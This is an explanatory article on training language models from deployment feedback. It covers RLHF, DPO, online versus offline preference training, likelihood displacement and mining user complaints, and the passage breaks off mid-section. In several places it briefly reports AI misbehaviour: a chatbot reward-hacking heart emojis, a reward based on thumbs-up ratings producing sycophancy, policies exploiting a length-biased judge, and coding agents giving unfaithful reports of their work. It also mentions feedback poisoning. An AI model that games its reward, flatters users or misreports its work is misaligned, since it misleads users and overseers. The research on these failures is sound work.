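# Aligning language models from live user feedback and on-policy distillation

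## What it means for a model to learn from its own use

Developers usually train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on collected text and examples of good answers, then test it and release it. The model then stays fixed until they ship the next version. In learning from deployment, the developer also records what people do and say while they use the model, and updates the model with those records. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract the heart emojis that users leave on replies. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can ship a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, each trained on how programmers responded to the previous one.

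Much of the data a model can learn from in use is ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user answers "I said YES or NO only." The user wanted only the first word of the reply. Standard training methods can't use this complaint as it is, because it comes with neither a score nor a written-out correct answer. Developers typically discard such exchanges, but a system that kept them could use them in several ways, depending on the training method.

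### How training changes a model's answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It builds an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. In the example, the policy divided its probability after "YES" between stopping and writing a comma, and training shifts probabilities like these.

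The most direct remedy is to have someone write the answer the user wanted, the single word YES, and train the model on it. This is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in a set of example answers written by people or other models. Because it can only make its examples more likely, training on the logged reply instead of a corrected one would make the model more likely to add the unwanted words next time.

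A developer can also record only that this answer was poor, without writing a better one. With enough such judgements, the developer can train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for an answer in place of a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually covers the whole answer, so one could not tell from a low score that "YES" was fine and the problem started at the comma.

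A reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference model, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*; the reference is normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\,[\,\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,]$$

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r its score, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β a number that sets how much drift costs.

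The second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The RLHF Book's *Problem Setup* chapter defines it as

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Suppose that after "YES" one policy stops half the time and adds a comma half the time, while another stops 99 times in 100 and adds a comma once. The divergence is about 1.61 (in natural logarithms) with the first policy as P and about 0.64 with the second as P. The formula weights each disagreement by how often P produces that outcome, and only the first policy writes the comma often enough for that disagreement to affect the total much.

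Training methods differ in which direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, which puts the data first, as the blogger nrehiew shows in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*. This penalises a model for giving little probability to anything in the data. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a method in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token. The method uses the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student first and penalises it for writing what the teacher would be unlikely to write.

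Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal as RLHF without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning, as Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, of which one is better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sets out the derivation. The policy that maximises the objective above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. One can run that relation backwards and read an implied reward off any policy, namely β log(π/π_ref). DPO adjusts the policy so that the chosen answer y_c has a higher implied reward than the rejected answer y_r, by minimising

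$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The complaint about YES and NO supplies only the rejected half of such a pair, and some person or model still has to write the other half. Kleine Buening and colleagues get round this by showing the model the complaint and comparing the probabilities it then gives to the tokens of its own earlier reply.

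### Three questions behind the word "online"

Researchers describe many of these methods as "online", and the word runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the answers it trains on, and off-policy when people, other models or older versions of the model wrote them. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) notes that answers sampled from the starting model count as off-policy once training has changed the model. The distinction matters because a model that learns only from someone else's answers gets little practice in the situations its own mistakes create. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into.

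Another question is whether new answers appear during training or the dataset stays fixed from the start. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and treats on-policy training as the special case in which every sample comes from the version being updated. Gao and colleagues instead call a method online if feedback on the current model's answers arrives in real time. Under either definition, the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether training is online. DPO, for example, can run on a stored dataset or on fresh answers, as long as something can judge them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one way to judge fresh answers, online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two answers and another language model picks the better one.

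No member of the public takes part in that arrangement. Whether the training signal comes from people using the model is a separate question, which much of the evidence for "online" training does not address. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods generally beat offline ones when both had moved equally far, in KL divergence, from the model they started from. That result concerns fresh samples, so it is not evidence for training on customers' reactions.

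The three answers vary independently:

| Set-up | Who wrote the answers | New answers during training? | Signal from real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a curated dataset | People or other models | No | No |
| DPO with online AI feedback | The current model | Yes | No, another model judges |
| On-policy distillation, as at Thinking Machines Lab | The current model | Yes | No, a teacher model scores |
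| Training on logged chats, Kleine Buening and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | No | Yes |
| Training on heart emojis, Han and colleagues | The model in training | Yes | Yes, by way of a reward model |
| Composer's updates, Jackson and colleagues | The current model, or nearly | Yes | Yes |

In the fourth row, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The users in those chats were complaining about answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require the probabilities that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to their own tokens. The logs do not contain them, so the team used an approximation. The Meta row is mixed in another way. Users reacted to answers in past conversations, and a reward model learned from those reactions, then scored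 new answers that no user had seen.

### The loop from one release to the next

A system that learns from deployment repeats a cycle. The developer releases a model, logs what users do with it, turns the logs into a training signal, updates the model, tests the new version and releases it. At Cursor, each cycle starts with billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours.

Some failures begin with how a model is released and how its use is logged, because these determine whose behaviour counts. Users leave a heart on roughly 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, and Han and colleagues observed that the hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets a bad answer and closes the window may leave no usable feedback. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, consist of one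 prompt and one answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop these because they contained no follow-up message to learn from.

The next step is to turn users' behaviour into a training signal, and that behaviour can be misread. A heart can mean that an answer was good, or only that the conversation ended warmly. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so Meta's reward model gave lower scores to some valid refusals. This step can also introduce sycophancy, which is telling users what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, and feedback poisoning, in which someone deliberately gives false feedback to steer the updated model.

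During the update, the main danger is reward hacking, where the model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for heart reactions, their model began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" An update can also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour, and it can upset the balance between reward signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

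Testing should catch these problems, but only if someone has built a test for them. OpenAI lists four kinds of check before a release: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's. A/B tests measure approval, so if approval also shaped the training signal, a model that has learned to flatter users will tend to pass. This happened with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

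Once an updated model is released, users react to its answers, so any remaining fault affects the next round of data. But the longer each round takes, the more the logs describe an outdated version of the model. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their five-hour cycle, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. A cycle that short presumably leaves little time for the slow expert trials on OpenAI's list.

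### Why developers want this, and what worries people about it

One argument for the loop is that paid annotators may not share users' preferences. RLHF normally relies on people who judge answers by written guidelines, and Han and colleagues object that this optimises for preferences defined by researchers, while real users have their own goals and values. They mostly assert this gap rather than measure it, but they did find that scores on the reward model for hearts tended to fall as scores on the safety model rose, and the safety model had learned from expert annotators. This suggests that the two groups want different things. It doesn't show that users' preferences should take priority, and Meta kept using the safety model. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor make a related argument about coding models, which mostly train in artificial environments. They say that a computer is much easier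 to simulate than the person directing it.

Fixed data also become outdated as models improve. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues ran plain supervised fine-tuning on the answers stored in WildFeedback, using Qwen3-4B, a small but much newer model. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with another model's, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Only creative writing improved. The age of the data probably doesn't fully explain the decline, since users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations, but much of the dataset consisted of answers from models that Qwen3-4B already outperformed.

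Use also produces a lot of data. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that serving models to users now takes more computing power than training them, and that almost everything users reveal in the process goes unused. But less of it is useful than the volume suggests. WildFeedback was made by filtering WildChat for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and only about 3% of WildChat remained.

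One worry about learning from users is that they can be wrong. The complaint about YES and NO was fair, but if the user had written "No, the capital of Australia is Sydney", the training system would have received the message in the same form, and a method that treats the follow-up as correct would have no independent way to check it. Users can also be swayed by flattery, and OpenAI concedes that their feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer. Feedback is also occasionally adversarial, according to Han and colleagues, who left such examples in the reward model's training data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could steer a continually updated model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, and that their method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

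## Preference training on fresh answers and on stored ones

Even accurate feedback becomes less useful as training goes on, because it concerns answers that the model may no longer give. Suppose a developer has collected pairs of answers in which people preferred a concise reply to a rambling one. After some training the model rarely rambles, so it has little left to learn from these pairs. It may also have started leaving out necessary warnings, a fault that none of the pairs show.

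Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two ways in which stored answers can differ from the model's own. The stored answers often differ from the start because another model wrote them, and developers can reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning their model on the dataset. A second mismatch develops during training as the model changes, and no preparation beforehand prevents it.

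### How DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss, −log σ(βm), depends on a pair of answers only through the margin m, which is log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss therefore falls whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, relative to where each started, and it puts no direct constraint on either probability. Take the question about whether water is wet, with "YES" as the chosen answer and "YES, water is wet." as the rejected one, and suppose that training could end in either of two ways:

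| | Before training | Intended result | Other possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "YES, water is wet." (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All other answers together | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

In both results, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has risen fivefold, so the loss is the same. But in the last column, the model gives the right answer half as often as before, and most of its probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which could include "NO".

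Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They attribute this to DPO pushing the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards something unrelated or opposite. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

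Displacement is also common in larger datasets. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the probability of the stored winning answers fell in all their runs, most sharply when they trained on stored data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected answers both lost probability on test prompts too.

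Displacement isn't always a fault. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that both stored answers may be mediocre, in which case a model should move probability to something better than either. Whether it does depends on how well it generalises from the pairs. Training on stored pairs doesn't check where the probability has gone. With fresh sampling, an answer that has become more likely starts to appear among the samples, and a judge can reject it. Fresh pairs can still cause displacement, though, because the analysis by Razin and colleagues applies equally to pairs sampled from the model during training.

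### Sampling, judging and updating in a loop

Online DPO keeps the loss and replaces the dataset with a loop. In the version by Guo and colleagues, each step goes as follows:

1. The current model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge, here another language model, picks the better one. It sees the pair in both orders, and the procedure averages its scores, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.
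3. The training program computes the DPO loss on this pair and updates the model.
4. The updated model writes the answers for the next prompt.

The same loop can use other judges. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta had the model write several answers to each chat prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. For maths problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped any problem where the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect.

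A developer can also sample less often. In iterated or "semi-online" DPO, one version of the model generates the answers for the next s updates, and then the newer version replaces it. Setting s to 1 gives online DPO, and never replacing the version that generates the answers gives offline DPO. A larger s saves time because many machines can generate all the answers for the next interval in parallel while training continues.

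Researchers were refreshing the data before DPO appeared in 2023. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early case, in which researchers gathered new human comparisons and updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week.

Online DPO needs judgments faster than a small group of people can give them. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, which took about 256,000 samples. They conclude that one user could never supply enough feedback to personalise a model this way. A service with millions of users might collect enough, although its users would mostly react to single answers rather than compare pairs.

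### Is it the fresh answers or the judge?

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with both online and offline DPO, and human raters preferred the online version. On a summarisation task, the online version won 63.74% of comparisons and lost 7.69%, with the rest tied. It won 58.60% and lost 20.20% on helpfulness, and won 60.26% and lost 3.84% on harmlessness. Offline DPO improved quickly at first, but its win rate on summaries dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online version kept improving.

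These figures don't isolate the effect of fresh answers, because people labelled the stored pairs while PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the one being trained, labelled the fresh ones. The team repeated the summarisation experiment with weaker judges. Gemini Pro scored the results and preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 82.12% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as judge, 46.71% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters rated the PaLM 2-XS version about the same as offline DPO (3.41 against 3.46 out of 5). So fresh answers with a weak judge were no better than stored answers with human labels, and possibly worse.

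Tang and colleagues controlled for this by giving both methods the same preference information. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel four datasets of stored pairs and later to score the trained models. For offline training, they trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh answers. Both methods used IPO, a close relative of DPO. Online training reached a higher peak score on all four datasets, even though the team tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training. The difference was smaller for harmlessness and for Chat Arena, a dataset of chatbot comparisons.

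Fresh sampling might help only because it supplies more varied answers, or because the smaller preference model adds new labels. To test this, the team saved every pair that an online run had generated, with its label. Training another model on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online result. Shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the benefit, except on Chat Arena. The shuffled set had the same answers and labels, so neither variety nor labelling can explain the loss. Shuffling changed the timing, so the model no longer saw each answer at the stage of training when it was likely to write something similar. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers can be somewhat out of date.

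Better stored answers didn't close the gap either. Offline training on a dataset of answers from a fully trained online policy barely improved on the starting model. Training worked better on pairs with at least one answer from the starting model, even if that answer was worse.

These experiments can't show how large the gap would be for a current commercial model. The policies were T5 models, an older family, with 770 million parameters in most runs and 11 billion in the largest, and the preferences came from another model instead of people. Because the experiments were controlled, though, the result is hard to attribute to the loss function or to extra preference data.

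### How stale answers can be

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of the refresh interval directly, starting each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model generated the answers for their offline runs, so a mismatch developed only as training changed the model. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

| New answers | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
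|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

In maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one, given standard errors of a little over one point on Math500. On chat, refreshing every ten updates was enough on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard score was lower at that interval, but the difference may not mean much, because with an older GPT-4 as judge the scores were 59.4 for every ten updates and 60.1 for every update. Chat training was too unstable at an interval of 100. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through the whole set every 32 updates and, at that interval, trained on the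 same answers about three times before a refresh.

These runs may have differed in more than the interval. The team kept the reference model fixed in some runs, and in others replaced it whenever they replaced the model that wrote the answers. When the reference model was not replaced in maths training, the answers from online DPO could suddenly become shorter, and their reward fell. Frequent refreshing also gives the model more chance to exploit its judge. In the chat runs, answers grew longer over time because the reward model favoured length, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version to keep.

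The work from 2026 mostly concerns reinforcement learning, where developers often reuse one batch of answers for several updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on Qwen3-8B-Base. Average accuracy was lower at 16 updates than at 4 for all three algorithms, with or without the paper's proposed correction for stale data. Yet 80% to 95% of the tokens still passed the paper's on-policy test, so even an old answer consists mostly of tokens that the current model might well have generated.

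*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about old answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It normally limits an update once a token has become more than about 20% more or less likely than when the model wrote it. The paper found that this limit blocks useful learning when answers are heavily reused, and that loosening it restores strong early progress. The harm came from updates that push down bad answers outside what the current model would produce. DPO also pushes down one answer in every pair, so stored pairs may carry a similar risk, but the paper didn't test DPO.

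*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training across languages, did test this. DPO on answers from a different model, aya-3B, improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own answers did better in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality. That fits the DeepMind results, but aya-3B is also the smaller model, so its answers may have been worse.

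### The coverage argument

Song and colleagues explain the advantage of online methods through coverage, which is how well the stored answers represent what a trained model might say. They measure it by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. In their analysis the reference model also wrote the stored answers, so a high ratio indicates an answer that is likely under the policy but rare in the data.

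They prove that DPO needs global coverage, a limit C_glo on this ratio for every possible policy. Online RLHF needs only local coverage, a limit C_loc for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The reason is easiest to see with three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. Suppose also that the best policy keeps this even split. DPO might arrive at 49% for each of the first two, which fits the stored data almost perfectly. The remaining 2% goes to the third answer, about which the data hold no information. In principle the KL penalty for this is infinite, because the reference probability is zero, but DPO looks only at stored answers and so never applies it. Online RLHF samples from the policy itself, so the third answer will eventually come up and incur the penalty. (A real language model gives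 every answer some probability, so the ratio would be very large, not infinite.)

The theorems put a limit on how far each method can fall short of the best policy π*:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

Here J is the RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the stored answers. C_loc is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. The result for RLHF also requires the reward model's scores to have fixed upper and lower limits. These are worst-case guarantees, so they show how DPO can fail but not how often it will.

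If the missing penalty is the problem, fresh answers should help even when nobody judges them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled answers only to compute the KL penalty. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.39% to 50.50% and cut the KL divergence from the reference model from 68.95 to 48.98. Its win rate was still lower than that of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores its fresh answers. Fresh answers thus appear to help partly by keeping the model near its starting point and partly by giving the judge relevant answers to assess.

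The shuffling experiment is consistent with the coverage argument, even though the shuffled pairs were as varied as the online ones and still gave poor results. Even a varied dataset contains only a tiny share of all possible answers, and training on the shuffled pairs didn't penalize what the model was currently writing. Both results suggest that variety alone isn't enough.

### How far better data or a better judge can close the gap

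Some evidence supports investing in better data or a better reward model rather than in constant sampling. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, both the size and the type of judge had a large effect. When they replaced PaLM 2-L with a fixed reward model in online DPO, the new version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original, although both trained on fresh answers.

The DeepMind results also include exceptions. On Chat Arena, fine-tuning on the better answer of each stored pair did about as well as the online equivalent. Larger policies narrowed the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs on two of three tasks, while the gap for ordinary stored data closed more slowly. Tang and colleagues also cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear gain from online training when the best-scoring answers already lay within the range of the stored data.

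The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can obtain stored answers close to what the model will write later in training. The shuffled pairs came closest, but producing them required an online run. For a short training run that changes the model little, answers sampled from the starting model may be close enough. A model that developers update repeatedly will eventually write answers unlike those in any fixed collection. In that case, a better judge is a reason to sample fresh answers, because it then evaluates the model's current behaviour.

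### How often to refresh answers, reward model and prompts

The evidence for using fresh data is strongest for answers. Developers should start with answers from the model they are about to train and replace them periodically, though not necessarily after every update. Replacing them every five to ten updates worked for chat and every 100 worked for maths, but these numbers depend on batch size, learning rate and how often prompts repeat. A better approach is to track how far the model has moved, for instance by its KL divergence from the version that generated the current answers, and to sample again when that grows. Calendar time is a poor guide because a model can change more in an hour of intensive training than in a week of light updates.

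Reward models also need refreshing, but none of these experiments compared different refresh intervals. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. A developer can detect this by having people judge a sample of current answers at each release, and retrain the reward model when it agrees with them less often. Anthropic's weekly cycle shows that such a schedule is workable, but it doesn't show that a week is the right interval. Judging may also get harder as the answers improve, since Guo and colleagues note that good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones.

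Researchers know least about the effect of prompts. All three teams that compared online with offline training used fixed collections of prompts, and Guo and colleagues list changes in what users ask as a problem they did not study. Meta has since compared recent with older prompts in a live test. For now it seems sensible to add new prompts as users' requests change while keeping a broad mix of older tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4 to 35.0, even though every answer was fresh. Training on maths and chat prompts together raised it to 57.3 and gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than training on chat prompts alone.

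## What users' reactions and replies reveal about an answer

A developer who wants users, rather than another language model, to judge a model's answers has to work with what those users do. Users rate a few answers, accept or edit some output, ask for another attempt, reply, leave, or return the next week. Any of these actions may show that an answer was good or bad, but each has other possible causes.

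*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured several of these signals in Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The logs cover 372 developers, who sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks in 2025.

| What the user does | How common it is | When it arrives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the answer | 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat; hearts on about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages | Usually within a minute or so | The user's mood, or a habit of rating only extremes |
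| Accepts, edits or undoes the output | Routine in code completion, rare in chat | Seconds, or longer if the user tests the code first | Accepting a draft in order to rewrite it, or a change of plan |
| Asks for another answer | Nam and colleagues suggest this signal but give no rate | Seconds | Curiosity about alternatives |
| Writes a follow-up with a positive or negative tone | About 8% of messages in Cider Chat | With the next message | A pasted error message, or the user's own misunderstanding |
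| Leaves | About a third of Cider Chat conversations ended after one message | Only after a period of silence | The user got what they needed |
| Returns another day | Measurable for anyone with an account | Days or weeks | Habit, or an employer's choice of tool |

Ratings are the most direct signal, but users choose whether to give them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may over-represent both very good and very bad exchanges. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that asking for ratings frequently can lower satisfaction. Clicks on results gave search engines a great deal of useful feedback, but a chatbot's answer seldom contains anything to click. The 2026 mouse-and-eye study looked for other signals that take no effort from users by recording the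 mouse and eye movements of 59 paid participants.

Acceptance is a useful signal for code completion, where a programmer either takes a suggestion or ignores it. In a chat, people can use an answer without explicitly accepting it. Coding agents make this kind of signal available again because they edit files themselves. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections (undoing or refusing the agent's work) and reports that the output is broken.

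It is hard to tell from a conversation's length or ending whether the user was satisfied. In Cider Chat, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones, so a long conversation may indicate a struggle. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, found that messages of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop, but thanks also often came at the end of a successful exchange. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), 16 users discussed bad conversations, and several described starting again or switching to a different company's model, either of which would look like an ordinary ending in the first company's logs.

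Return visits are an even slower and less specific signal. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between a developer's average sentiment over four weeks and whether they used the tool in the next four. Even a strong correlation would not have shown which answers made people stop using the tool.

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

Follow-up messages contain the most detail, and researchers have mostly studied them in two public datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, many from people who were trying the models out. WildChat comes from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 (Potts and Sudhof, 2026, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*).

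Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted feedback into five categories:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user says the answer is wrong and explains how ("No, I wanted...").
- The user says the answer is wrong without explaining.
- The user asks for something the answer should have included.
- The user praises or thanks the model.

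They gave these definitions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and prompted it to copy out any feedback in a conversation and name its category. A script then discarded any passage that didn't appear in the user's messages. The categories were essential. When the team asked only for text that revealed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the feedback that a person had marked by hand. Often it had picked the user's original request, which came before any answer.

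Even with the categories, extraction was inaccurate. One of the researchers read 300 LMSYS conversations, kept 223 after filtering, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 were correct, and it put 38 of those in the right category. The method produced 173,859 examples from the full dataset, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. If the accuracy in the test held, only about 75,000 of these were real feedback.

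In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a longer list of signs to look for, nine of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. They found signals in 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4's labels agreed moderately with human experts' labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their method on 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations, it found feedback in 485. The higher rate probably reflects both broader categories and false positives, so feedback rates are hard to interpret without knowing how each study defined feedback.

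Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset from users' complaints. In each of its 20,281 preference pairs, the rejected answer is the one that drew the complaint. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote the preferred answer to match, with an added instruction to be safe. Training on these pairs raised the Arena-Hard score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4 to 32.4. Training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset without user feedback, raised it to 30.5, so most of the gain came from GPT-4's writing. User feedback made more difference in another version, where the model in training wrote both answers in each pair. Qwen 2 trained this way scored 36.1 with WildFeedback and 29.2 with UltraFeedback.

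Among later methods, *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) converts users' replies into explicit rules for revising the answer and ignores replies that change the subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead have the model learn directly from the follow-up message, without extracting rules.

Both public datasets contain chats with models from 2024 or earlier, and newer measurements vary widely. In Cider Chat, an automatic classifier labeled about 7% of messages negative and 1% positive. It matched human labels in 75% of the cases checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found dissatisfaction in 17.9% of its comparison messages and 40.3% of messages from sessions where users had challenged an agent's account of its work.

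ChatGPT's users appear happier than users of coding tools. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, also classified users' follow-up messages automatically. For every negative follow-up in mid-2025 there were over four positive ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The type of task explains some of the difference, because technical help was among the lowest-rated uses of ChatGPT and self-expression was the highest-rated. The classifiers may also differ in what they count as positive.

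All these figures depend on an outsider's reading of the user's words. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) used a dataset of 107 dialogues in which ChatGPT users marked the answers that dissatisfied them themselves. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages were replies to such answers. Because the dataset is so small, it is better suited to testing classifiers than to estimating how often users are dissatisfied.

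### Results of training on complaints

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond showing that an answer failed. The researchers collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. As a control, GPT-4o-mini also answered randomly chosen requests. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using 20,000 of the new answers in each run. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

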